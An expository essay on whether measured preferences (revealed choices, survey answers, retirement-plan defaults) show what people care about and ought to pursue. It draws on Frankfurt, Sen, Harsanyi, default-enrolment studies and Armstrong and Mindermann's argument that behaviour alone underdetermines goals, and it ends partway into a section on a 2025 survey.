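# Measured human preferences as evidence of what people care about and should care about

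## What can be measured about preferences, and what an ideal objective is

A preference is, at minimum, a ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher. Economists infer rankings from purchases, pollsters from answers to questions, and companies that train chatbots from users' ratings. They then use the rankings to decide which pension plan an employer should offer, which treatment a hospital should fund, or which reply a machine should learn to give. Doing so treats a measured ranking as a guide to an ideal objective, the goal that others ought to pursue on behalf of a person or group, which may differ from the goal that fits people's behaviour. Whether this is sound is a question for ethics and for welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges whether a policy leaves people better or worse off. Part of the difficulty is that "preference" refers to several things,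 which can conflict within a single person.

### A smoker who wants to stop

Ruth, an invented but ordinary case, smokes a pack a day and says she wants to stop. She enjoys each cigarette but wishes she didn't crave the next one.

An observer can infer from her purchases that she ranks smoking above not smoking. A ranking inferred from what someone chooses or does is called a revealed preference. She gives an interviewer the opposite ranking, and a ranking that someone reports herself is called a stated preference. (Stated preferences include answers to hypothetical choices, such as whether she would press a button that removed the habit overnight.) A researcher could also measure her experienced well-being, which is how good or bad her life feels to her over time, by asking her at random moments of the day how she feels. She would probably report feeling good while smoking. Her wish to be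 rid of the craving is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on second-order preferences in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to crave the drug, so as to understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. The doctor has the second-order desire without the volition. Ruth has a volition because she wants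 her desire to stop to be the one that produces action.

In MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, Frankfurt's unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and not to take it, and wants the second to be the one he acts on. A "wanton" addict has the same conflict but no preference about which desire prevails. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, that the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug. Both addicts take it, so a record of purchases would not distinguish them from each other or from a contented addict who would not give up the craving.

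Ruth's normative preference is the ranking that represents her actual interests, whatever she chooses or says. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) observes that economists usually assume normative and revealed preferences are identical. It treats this assumption as reasonable in some cases, such as a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla, a taste the parlour should cater to. It also identifies conditions under which the two are likely to differ, including passive choice and complexity. Normative preferences can't be measured directly, so anyone who wants to know Ruth's has to argue for it from the other measurements.

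Many people are in Ruth's position. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, uses a national household survey to estimate that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. It reports that 67.7% wanted to stop, 53.3% had tried within the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. A sceptic could say that some smokers claimed to want to stop because they thought the interviewer hoped to hear it, and the paper lists social desirability bias among the survey's limitations. The attempts are harder to dismiss, because trying to stop is unpleasant and 36.3% of those who tried used medication such as nicotine patches or gum. So even choices give mixed evidence of preferences, since the same person buys both cigarettes and patches. Among the youngest smokers, aged 18 to 24, 56.5% wanted to stop, yet 74.4% had tried to within the year. The margins of error are wide and the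 second figure includes people who had already quit, but some of these smokers may have tried, failed and stopped wanting to quit.

Economists have traditionally disregarded self-reports because people can say what they like without consequence. Beshears and colleagues reply that people also act for show, and that it would be strange to infer someone's interests without considering her own view of them. Self-reports can also capture preferences when there is no behaviour to observe. A researcher can ask a diner in the afternoon how many courses she plans to eat, whereas her behaviour shows only what she orders once she is at the restaurant.

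### What consistent choices establish

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. Earlier economists, such as William Stanley Jevons, had treated utility as a quantity of happiness, which nobody could measure with much certainty. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the classical models start with a preference, such as one for whatever gives more pleasure, and derive choices from it, while Samuelson's revealed preference theory starts with the choices and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of them.

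An ordering can represent someone's choices only if, when she chooses A with B available, she does not choose B at another time with A available. Suppose Ruth has $18, a pack of cigarettes costs $8 and a coffee costs $2. She spends all her money on two packs and one coffee, although she could have bought one pack and three coffees for $14. If she buys that second basket the next day, with the same money and at the same prices, she breaks the condition. She does not break it if a tax has meanwhile raised the price of a pack to $12, because the first basket would then cost $26, more than she has.

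In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases meets a version of this condition that also rules out longer cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), there is a utility function that those purchases maximise. This guarantees only that some ranking fits the purchases. A smoker who buys the same brand every morning can pass the test, and so can a wanton. The test also requires that the observer know what else was on offer and that the buyer's tastes stay the same from one purchase to the next.

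*Debiasing or regularisation?* describes the consensus in welfare economics before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s. Economists assumed that people's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation and visible in choice, and treated those preferences as a measure of each person's welfare. Psychological experiments have since undermined the assumptions of consistency and independence from context. But even if every assumption held, it would be open to question whether preferences measure welfare.

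In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen criticises economists for giving a person a single preference ordering and expecting it to represent his interests, his welfare, his view of what he ought to do, and his behaviour. Sen writes that someone with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool". A blog post, *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), reproduces this passage, the best known in the paper.

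His argument depends on distinguishing three motives, which Peter and Schmid (2005) list in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People act from sympathy when someone else's situation affects their own welfare. If Ruth stops smoking at home because her son's cough distresses her, her choice still reflects her own welfare, since it spares her distress. Commitment breaks this link between choice and welfare. Suppose Ruth stops because she promised her father, expects to be less happy as a result, and would keep the promise even if nobody could ever find out that she had broken it. An economist who infers her welfare from her behaviour would then wrongly conclude that stopping made her better off.

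A defender of the older view can always answer that Ruth must have preferred to keep the promise, or she would not have kept it. But "preferred" then means whatever moved her, so the ranking no longer represents her welfare in particular, and nothing about her good follows from it. Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. One of Ruth's rankings puts the cigarette first, another puts abstaining first, and her metaranking places the second ranking above the first. Sen's proposal came from economics, but it is very close to what Frankfurt had described six years earlier.

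### From choice rates to values

Real people break Samuelson's condition often, and frequently for dull reasons: they were in a hurry, or they misread the label. Statisticians cope by letting chance into the choice. In a random utility model each option has a value, $u_A$ or $u_B$, to which the moment adds a random disturbance, and the person takes whichever total is higher. With the disturbance that modellers most often assume (independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the chance of choosing A over B works out as

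$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(u_A-u_B))}$$

Equal values give A a 50% chance of beating B. If A's value is higher by 1, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. In practice, analysts observe the choices and infer the difference in value, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins 73 times in 100, the estimated difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. One strength of the model is that its predictions can be tested. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A's value is 2 higher than C's, and A should beat C 88% of the time.

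The difference of 1 is measured in units of the size of the disturbance, which has no natural connection to welfare. If tiring people out or wording the question badly doubled the disturbance, the same underlying values would produce a choice rate of 62%, which the analyst would read as a difference of 0.5. A difference of 1 can also come from either one person who wavers or a group that disagrees. If 73 people in 100 always choose A and the other 27 always choose B, the pooled data again give a difference of 1, although nobody wavers and no single ranking describes the group.

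Now suppose that Ruth smokes on 73 of 100 afternoons when the packet is in front of her, but says in 90 of 100 interviews that she would rather stop. The formula places smoking about 1 unit above abstaining when fitted to the afternoons, and about 2.2 units below when fitted to the interviews. It fits both sets of data and gives no reason to believe one over the other.

### What is good for her, and what is right

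Choosing between them depends partly on what the ranking is for. In *A preference-based theory of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1998) divides ethics into the problem of personal well-being, which is how to live well from one's own point of view, and the problem of morality, which is how to live well from a moral point of view. Even if smoking were good for Ruth, that would not make it morally acceptable for her to smoke in the car with her son.

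A survey answer can reflect what a person thinks is good for her or what she thinks is morally right, and the answer alone may not show which. Suppose Ruth, a smoker, tells a pollster that she favours a higher tax on cigarettes. She may think the tax would help her to stop, or she may think smokers ought to pay for their hospital care, even though the tax would make her poorer. In the second case, her answer is a moral judgement of the sort that Sen had in mind, and it is little evidence of what is good for her.

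Philosophers disagree about how a person's preferences relate to her own good. Some hold that being well off consists in getting what one prefers, so a thing is good for someone because she prefers it. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes this view but limits it to informed preferences. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject it because people often care about things other than their own interests, and because false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They treat preferences as evidence instead. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve those interests, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.

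The evidential view would appeal to a government because it lets a ministry keep using preference data without first deciding what well-being is. Hersch's *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?* presents Hausman's later version of the view, from 2012, as a response to this wish to stay agnostic. Sarch (2015) objects that the defence is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence available. The ministry's agnosticism seems to prevent it from showing this, because checking whether preferences are good evidence of well-being requires some other way of telling what well-being is.

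How strong a preference is as evidence of someone's interests depends on what caused it. Ruth's smoking is evidence that smoking serves her interests only to the extent that she would be more likely to smoke if it did than if it did not. If she would accept an offered cigarette 9 times in 10 when smoking served her interests, and nicotine dependence would make her accept it just as often when it did not, the ratio of the two chances is 1. Her behaviour is then no evidence about her interests, however many cigarettes the observer counts. Her answer to the interviewer may be better evidence. If she would say "I want to stop" 8 times in 10 when stopping would serve her interests and 2 times in 10 when it would not, hearing her say it multiplies the odds that stopping would serve them by four. These figures are made up, and getting real ones would require studying the causes of what she does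 and says.

On the constitutive view, a preference is not evidence of anything further, so a suspicious cause cannot make it unreliable evidence. Someone who holds this view needs a different reason to discount the craving.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argued that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He called this principle preference autonomy, and he defended it against two older kinds of utilitarianism. Hedonists measure a person's good by pleasure and pain. Harsanyi replied that someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, not themselves. G. E. Moore measured a person's good by mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in philosophy or friendship. Harsanyi replied that people do not aim only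 at such states, and that he could not see how anyone would prove that they should.

He nevertheless thought it absurd that we should have the same duty to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones, so he distinguished manifest preferences from true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown in behaviour, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or a strong emotion of the moment. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, after reasoning with the greatest possible care, in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. Later philosophers developed ideas of this kind into full-information theories of the good. Harsanyi counted only true preferences towards social utility, the total he wanted morality to maximise. Ruth's manifest preference is to smoke. Her true preference is presumably to stop, but that is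 a prediction about what she would want under ideal conditions that nobody will ever observe her in.

The distinction also solves a problem with Harsanyi's own method of measurement. He proposed to judge how strongly people want things partly from the risks they take to get them. If a man has risked his life to escape a despotic government that kept him out of university, Harsanyi reasoned, then education matters a great deal to him, and others should give high priority to helping him get it. By the same test, a smoker like Ruth who knows the figures on lung cancer wants her cigarettes very much. Harsanyi called risk-taking one indication of strong feeling, other things being equal, which they are not for Ruth. But we can't tell this from the risks she takes without considering what she would want under better conditions.

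Harsanyi recognized that a well-informed, clear-headed sadist may truly prefer that other people suffer, so he excluded from social utility every preference that springs from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that our moral commitments to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. He noted that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed.

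The exclusion is attractive, but it changes the basis of the theory, because Harsanyi derives it from an idea of what morality is rather than from anyone's preferences. It would hold even if most people were sadists. It also concerns only what is right, and leaves open whether the sadist's satisfaction is good *for the sadist*. The boundary is vague in places. For example, it is unclear whether resentment of an injustice should be excluded. Harsanyi conceded that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major advance for utilitarianism, and he left it for another occasion.

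### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals pass from sentences about what is to sentences about what ought to be without explaining how they got there. Preference research makes the same passage tempting. The smoking survey of VanFrank and colleagues seems to sit very close to a conclusion about policy, until one writes out the lines in between:

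1. About two thirds of American smokers say that they want to stop.
2. They would still want to stop if they had all the facts and reasoned carefully.
3. What a person would want for herself in those conditions is good for her.
4. Governments ought to promote what is good for people, at least where doing so harms nobody else.
5. So governments ought to help smokers to stop.

Line 1 is a measurement. Line 2 is a prediction that further research could support or count against. Lines 3 and 4 are premises, not findings. Line 3 comes from the preference theorist and amounts to Harsanyi's preference autonomy applied to true preferences. Line 4 is a separate moral premise, which the argument needs because a fact about what is good for Ruth does not by itself give anyone else a duty. Replacing lines 2 and 3 with the claim that whatever people choose is good for them would defeat the argument for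 helping smokers without changing any of the survey results. A follower of Hausman and McPherson would weaken line 3 to say that informed wishes are a reliable sign of what is good for a person, and would then need some account of what that good is.

More data would not remove the need for a premise like line 3. If a poll found that 95% of people agreed with line 3, that would be another fact about what people think. It would bear on whether line 3 is true only if popular agreement is a guide to such questions, which the poll did not measure.

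Harsanyi did offer a reason for accepting it. He argued that when we say a man wants something that is bad for him, the remark only makes sense if we mean that what he is now after conflicts with his deeper preferences. Hedonists can also make sense of the remark, as a claim that the thing will hurt him. They would want to know how Ruth's days would feel with and without cigarettes, and neither her purchases nor her answers settle that.

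## Retirement saving choices that change with the default

Ruth's purchases conflict with what she tells an interviewer. Retirement savers can be harder to interpret, because their choices conflict with each other. Those choices may depend on something as minor as the default, which is what happens when a new employee ignores a form.

### One firm, two enrolment rules

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that workers pay into from their wages. Until April 1998, new employees at a large health care and insurance firm had to sign up to join its plan. From then on, the firm enrolled them automatically, at 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Under both rules the firm added 50 cents to each dollar a worker saved, up to 6% of salary.

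Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that participation in one firm's retirement plan was much higher under automatic enrolment. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in a later book chapter, put the rise at 48 percentage points among new hires. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, reanalysed a modified sample from the same firm and found a smaller gap, with 49.1% of employees participating when they had to opt in and 85.9% when the firm enrolled them.

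The default also affected how much people saved. Many of the automatically enrolled workers kept the default 3% contribution rate and the fund the firm had picked for them, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. A worker who stayed at 3% received only half of the available matching money.

Beshears and colleagues describe similar results at four other companies. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of workers had joined the retirement plan when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when they were enrolled automatically.

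A default like this is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that should not matter to the chooser's interests. Whether Ruth would be better off with a pension doesn't depend on which box her employer has already ticked. The default may carry information, though, because a worker could reasonably take it as advice from an employer who knows more about pensions. Madrian and Shea thought that this explained part of the effect, along with inertia. But Goldin and Reck point out that colleagues who had joined under the old rule didn't move towards 3%, as they should have if workers took it as advice.

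So an economist who infers preferences from choices would conclude from one year's hires that about half of workers want to be in the plan, and from the next year's hires that nearly all do.

### How much of the effect lasts

Participation in the first months is a poor measure of how much people end up saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation (which raises a worker's contribution by 1% of income each year unless she declines), or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared 55,937 people hired in the year before each change with 62,430 hired in the year after. They then calculated the constant saving rate that would have left each worker with the balance she actually kept, after subtracting withdrawals and any employer money she forfeited by leaving early.

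The policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income, judging by the first year's contributions and assuming that 85% of workers accept auto-escalation. The full calculation gave 0.6%.

Part of the gap closed because workers under the old rules caught up. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. Auto-escalation was less popular than economists had thought. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% of workers accepted the first scheduled increase and 29% accepted the third. Many people left their jobs before they could keep the employer's contributions. Workers who left took out 42% of their balances in cash.

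The estimate is based on only nine firms and on the assumption that people who change jobs behave the same way at the next one. But workers elsewhere also withdraw their savings early. Alight, a pension administrator with more than two million participants, reported that 40% of departing workers cashed out their entire balance.

These results may not show what workers wanted all along. The catching-up suggests that many who had not joined did want to but took a while to do it, and the cashing-out suggests that others never wanted their money locked away. But Choi and colleagues mention a model in which a single weakness, giving too much weight to the present, stops people from opting out and later makes them spend the money as soon as they can reach it.

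They also describe Choukhmane (2024), who reproduces the main patterns using only a $250 cost of switching, frequent job changes and an employer match that workers earn slowly. In his model, a new employee who ignores the form is making a sensible decision to wait. Enrolment records alone are therefore not enough to distinguish workers who procrastinate from those who have good reason to wait.

### Why saving choices can mislead

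Beshears and colleagues name five factors that tend to make revealed preferences differ from normative ones. Passive choice is the one involved in the default effect. Each day's delay makes almost no difference, so a worker who fully intends to change her contribution tomorrow can keep putting it off for years.

Complexity also lowers participation in retirement plans. For every ten funds an employer adds to the menu, participation falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. When two firms let workers join by accepting a single preset contribution rate and mix of investments, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, even though every other option was still available.

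People also have limited personal experience of retirement. Credit card users learn to pay on time after being charged late fees, but people who discover in retirement that they saved badly can't start over. They also seem to learn little from watching others. When the energy company Enron and two other large firms collapsed, their employees lost retirement savings invested in company shares, yet workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' shares.

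Marketing by third parties is a fourth factor. Funds that track the S&P 500 share index are nearly identical, yet the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest. Differences in customer service do not explain the gap, which Beshears and colleagues attribute partly to branding.

The last factor is intertemporal choice, where the trouble can be shown with arithmetic. Suppose that saving costs Ruth 4 units of satisfaction when she does it and brings her 6 units one period later. She gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later period. Thinking about it in advance, she values the plan at

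$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4)+\tfrac{1}{2}(6)=1,$$

so she decides to save. When the day comes, the cost is in the present and gets full weight, so the same plan is worth

$$-4+\tfrac{1}{2}(6)=-1,$$

and she doesn't. If she could have bound herself in advance she would have revealed a preference for saving, and since she couldn't, she reveals one against it. Economists call this pattern present bias. The numbers contain no mistake about facts or sums, so better information would not help her.

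### Six ways round the problem

Beshears and colleagues still treat choices as evidence. They propose six ways of estimating normative preferences, each of which uses some of what people do or say and discounts the rest.

In structural estimation, a researcher writes down a model of everything that drives behaviour, including errors, fits it to data, and then decides which parts count. In a model of saving, she might respect people's attitudes to investment risk but disregard their impatience, except for the part that reflects the chance of dying first. That decision rests on moral philosophy rather than the data, and it greatly changes the weight given to future benefits. The saving behaviour of American households implies that they discount the future by about 5% a year, so a benefit thirty years away gets 23% of the weight of one today. The annual risk of death for a 40-year-old was about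 0.2%, and discounting at that rate would give the same benefit about 94%.

An employer can nearly eliminate the default by asking employees to make an active decision about enrolling. One firm told new employees to say yes or no to the savings plan within 30 days, and about 95% answered. The enrolment rate was between the usual opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. An active decision removes inertia, but it doesn't reduce confusion, present bias or the influence of marketing.

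**Asymptotic choice** gives most weight to workers who have been in the plan for years, because people's later choices may be better than their early ones. It would count the 80% participation rate at month 20 more heavily than the 25% rate at month one. But the workers who remain are not the same group as those who started. Workers who expect to leave within a year may have good reason not to participate, and they will have left by month 20.

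If some workers save too much by mistake and others too little, the errors may cancel out, and the average contribution may be about right for the average worker. That average could be a reasonable default, but not a rule for everyone, because workers' needs differ. If the errors all run in one direction, the average will be wrong in that direction too. The standard example is workers who hold their employer's shares, because on average they believe those shares are less risky than a diversified fund.

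At one company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. It would be odd for so many people to pretend to be unhappy with their own pensions, and procrastination would explain why some planned to save more and then did not.

The last method, informed preferences, relies on people with training and no conflict of interest, or on the choices others make once they have been taught. Teaching is hard, though. Some employees over 59½ lost money by not enrolling, because they could have collected their employer's match and withdrawn it without penalty. A two-page survey that explained the match did not get them to enrol.

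Beshears and colleagues regard the methods as complementary. They would let a government steer people through a default that anyone is free to reject, but only where several methods agree. They think retirement saving meets this condition. Where the methods conflict, they would have the government withdraw.

However, active decisions, later choices and informed choices all rest on the assumption that a more deliberate decision is closer to a person's interests. That is plausible for pensions, but if it were wrong, all three methods would tend to be wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

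### A rule that never overrules choice

One could avoid guessing at people's errors. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose counting A as better than B for someone only if she never chooses B when A is available. They show that, under weak assumptions, the resulting rankings are never circular, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. Bernheim later defends the approach in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, arguing that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind people's choices.

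Suppose Ruth saves 3% when 3% is the default and 6% when 6% is the default, but never chooses to save nothing when either rate is available. The rule ranks both rates above saving nothing, but it doesn't rank them against each other because she has chosen each over the other.

At the insurance firm, the only options are in and out. If Ruth stays out under opt-in enrolment and stays in under automatic enrolment, she has chosen each option when the other was available, so the rule ranks neither above the other. In her case, the rule can't determine whether the firm should have changed its form, and the change affected participation only among people like her.

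Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion leaves some options unranked, and they allow analysts to refine it by discarding choices there is reason to distrust. An analyst who attributes Ruth's choices under opt-in to procrastination can discard them and conclude that she favours enrolment. Another who attributes her staying in the plan to inattention can discard that choice instead and conclude that she favours her full wage. For people whose behaviour depends on the default, the criterion therefore can't rank the two options unless the analyst makes an assumption about which choices were errors.

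In practice, employers almost never see the same new employee under both rules. They see Ruth once, so they can't tell whether she would have acted differently the year before.

### Who would have enrolled anyway

Goldin and Reck found a way to get past this obstacle for groups, if not for individuals. Under the opt-in rule 49.1% of workers enrolled, which took effort. Under automatic enrolment 14.1% stayed out, which also took effort. If the two years' hires are alike, and if nobody enrols *only* when enrolling is harder, the workforce divides as follows:

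| Group | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Would enrol under either rule | 49.1% |
| Would stay out under either rule | 14.1% |
| Would follow the default | 36.8% |

The workers in the top two rows choose consistently. They make up 63.2% of the workforce, and 77.7% of them (49.1/63.2) enrol.

Goldin and Reck need two more assumptions to read that share as a preference. The first is that the default doesn't change what workers want. The second, which they call the consistency principle, is that people who choose the same option under both rules prefer it. The second could fail, because workers whose present bias keeps them out of the plan under any rule would look like people who prefer not to save. The consistent choosers who stayed out were disproportionately young and badly paid, which would fit either present bias or a real preference. Goldin and Reck lean towards a real preference, because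 the groups least keen on enrolling were also the most likely to leave their jobs within two years, before they could keep the employer's match.

The assumption about contrarians matters less. If 5% of workers did the opposite of whatever the default is, 44.1% would always enrol and 9.1% never would, and the share of consistent choosers who favour enrolment would rise from 78% to 83%. Contrarians can only move the estimate towards 50%, so 78% is a lower bound.

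The enrolment rates and these assumptions alone don't show what the other 37%, who follow the default, prefer. If all of them would rather be out of the plan, 49% of the workforce favours enrolment, and if all of them would rather be in, 86% does. Applying the 78% figure to them assumes that people who follow defaults want the same things as people who don't, and Goldin and Reck found evidence against this. Workers earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to favour the plan.

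One remedy is to assume that people who follow the default resemble consistent choosers of the same age, sex, race and income. That gives an estimate of 71% in favour. Another is to assume that, within each such group, people follow the default when they have little to gain from overriding it, so the plan makes little difference to them either way. The estimate then drops to 56%. The estimates of 78%, 71% and 56% all come from the same records, and they differ because they rest on different assumptions about why people follow the default.

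An experiment could narrow this down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gives a random half of its new employees a much simpler form. With the old form, 49% opt in when enrolment is voluntary and 14% opt out when it is automatic. With the simple form, 55% opt in and 24% opt out. The share of workers who would make the same choice under either default therefore rises by 16 percentage points, from 63% to 79%. Workers who want to enrol account for 6 of those 16 points, so 38% of the workers who stop following the default favour the plan. Goldin and Reck derive this method but had no pension data to test it on. It would still leave out anyone who follows the default however simple the form becomes.

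They also note a more radical possibility, that people who follow the default have no preference that matters here. On that view, the analysis ends at 78%, and it is a mistake to ask what the others "really" want.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise a common strategy in behavioural welfare economics, which is to treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this strategy, which they call preference purification, implicitly models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that garbles the agent's instructions. Thoma (2020), who considers Sugden's critique powerful, reports that he has since called the approach a "New Consensus".

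Estimates like 71% and 56% are open to challenge because they assume that everyone who follows the default has a preference about the plan which their behaviour hides. Suppose Ruth had unlimited attention, perfect self-control and no false beliefs about pensions. She might then want the same thing under both rules, but good reasoning doesn't guarantee it. She has to weigh a holiday this summer against comfort at seventy, and logic doesn't determine how much weight to give each. If the weights she settles on depend on which option she looks at first, it isn't obvious what error she has made.

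The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who with McPherson treats preferences as evidence of well-being, replied in the same journal. He divided the critique into three charges and questioned each: that there is no psychological basis for attributing purified preferences to people, that there is little evidence about what those preferences are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose rather than try to satisfy purified preferences. He also distinguished his own position from that of the behavioural economists the critique targeted. The three economists accepted in their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, that he does not fully endorse purification.

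Defenders of purification usually deny that it needs an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* develops this defence by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, a purified preference is the one Ruth would have if her attitudes fit together, and it need not already exist inside her.

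This answers the psychological charge but leaves open which attitudes a person should revise. Ruth wishes she saved more but can't be bothered with the form. She could become coherent either by filling it in or by dropping the wish. An economist who recommends filling it in has judged, perhaps rightly, that her wish matters more than her reluctance, but that judgment doesn't follow from coherence alone.

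Sugden's side also has a difficulty. An employer who only wants to make choosing easy can simplify the form and offer fewer funds, but must still decide what happens to employees who never return it. Even at the firm that required an active decision, 5% of employees ignored the reminders, and the firm left them out of the plan.

### A goal and its opposite

How much could an observer learn about Ruth's preferences by knowing what she would do in every possible situation, under every default and every wording of the form? Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied a general version of this question in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They wrote about machines that learn people's goals by watching them, but their result applies to any observer.

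They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function $R$, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them. The other is a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. Her complete pattern of behaviour, $\pi$, is what the planner produces from the reward:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out the two parts. Ruth's habit of leaving forms alone fits all of these:

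- She wants a pension and procrastinates.
- She wants her full wage now and procrastinates.
- She wants precisely to do what she does, leaving each form as she finds it, and plans perfectly.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- She wants never to leave a form as she finds it, and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

The last description is the third with both parts reversed. We can do this to any pair. Given a planner $p$, let $q$ be the planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so $q(R)=p(-R)$. Then $q(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. If a goal explains someone's behaviour, the opposite goal explains it just as well when the planner is reversed too. More observations can't tell the two pairs apart, because both predict the same behaviour in every case.

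Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a scientist's usual preference for simpler theories doesn't favor the sensible descriptions over the last three, which seem silly. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed theory is hardly longer than the original.

The theory that Ruth is a perfect planner who wants exactly what she does is also short. Any pair that explains her behaviour must contain enough information to generate $\pi$, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Adding a few lines to that program gives the theory "she wants to do $\pi$, and does what she wants", which is therefore within a few lines of the simplest theory possible. A realistic account of Ruth, with her hopes for old age and her particular weaknesses, is probably longer,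 because it also specifies which of her actions are mistakes, and her behaviour alone doesn't contain that information.

Whether a theory takes only a "few lines" depends on the programming language. Designing a language in which sensible theories about people are short would work, but the designer would already have had to decide which theories are sensible. The objection that a creature who always acted against her own goals would soon starve also fails, because it assumes that she wants to eat.

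We can still infer what people want, and we do so all day with fair success, but we rely on assumptions that we can't derive from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Goldin and Reck's consistency principle is one of them. If Ruth always chose the option she wanted less, she could choose the same option under both defaults and be wrong both times. Only the principle rules out this possibility. The methods of Beshears and colleagues rely on other assumptions, such as that experience improves choices or that people who have studied a subject err less.

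Such assumptions can be argued for, but some require us to believe more than others. We assume very little in supposing that people generally aren't trying to ruin themselves, and more in supposing that people who follow the default have little at stake. At the insurance firm, replacing that second assumption with the assumption that default-followers resemble colleagues of the same age, sex, race and income changed the estimate by 15 percentage points. If Ruth tells her employer that she meant to join and kept forgetting, we could settle her case by taking her at her word, but we would then be assuming that what people say they want is a better guide than what they do.

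## A survey of what people want from life

A government could try taking people at their word about what they want from life, as an employer can with Ruth about a pension. For *What Do People Want?*, five economists (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gathered answers that might make this possible. They asked Americans to choose between small changes in 126 aspects of their lives, from their children's health to their enjoyment of risky situations, and estimated how much each aspect matters to the people who answered.

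### Why happiness scores were not enough

Many surveys ask people how happy they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. A government that tried to raise the average answer would be assuming that happiness or satisfaction is what people want. In 2012, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this assumption in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* They described pairs of options, such as better pay or more sleep, and asked people which option they would choose and which would give them higher well-being. The two answers usually matched, but people sometimes expected to choose the option they thought would leave them less happy, and some of these mismatches were systematic.

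Those choices could be mistakes, or they could show that people want other things besides happiness. In 2014 some of the same economists took the second view and proposed a broader index of well-being. The index, which they described in an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), would combine many survey questions and weight each one by people's stated preferences. Their data were incomplete because they had asked respondents to choose between "slightly more" of one thing and "much more" of another without asking how much of either they already had.

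### How the survey worked

For their new survey, Benjamin and colleagues started from a list of over 2,000 aspects of well-being, meant to cover anything a person might care about, and analysed 126 of them. They looked for ends rather than means, such as financial security rather than income.

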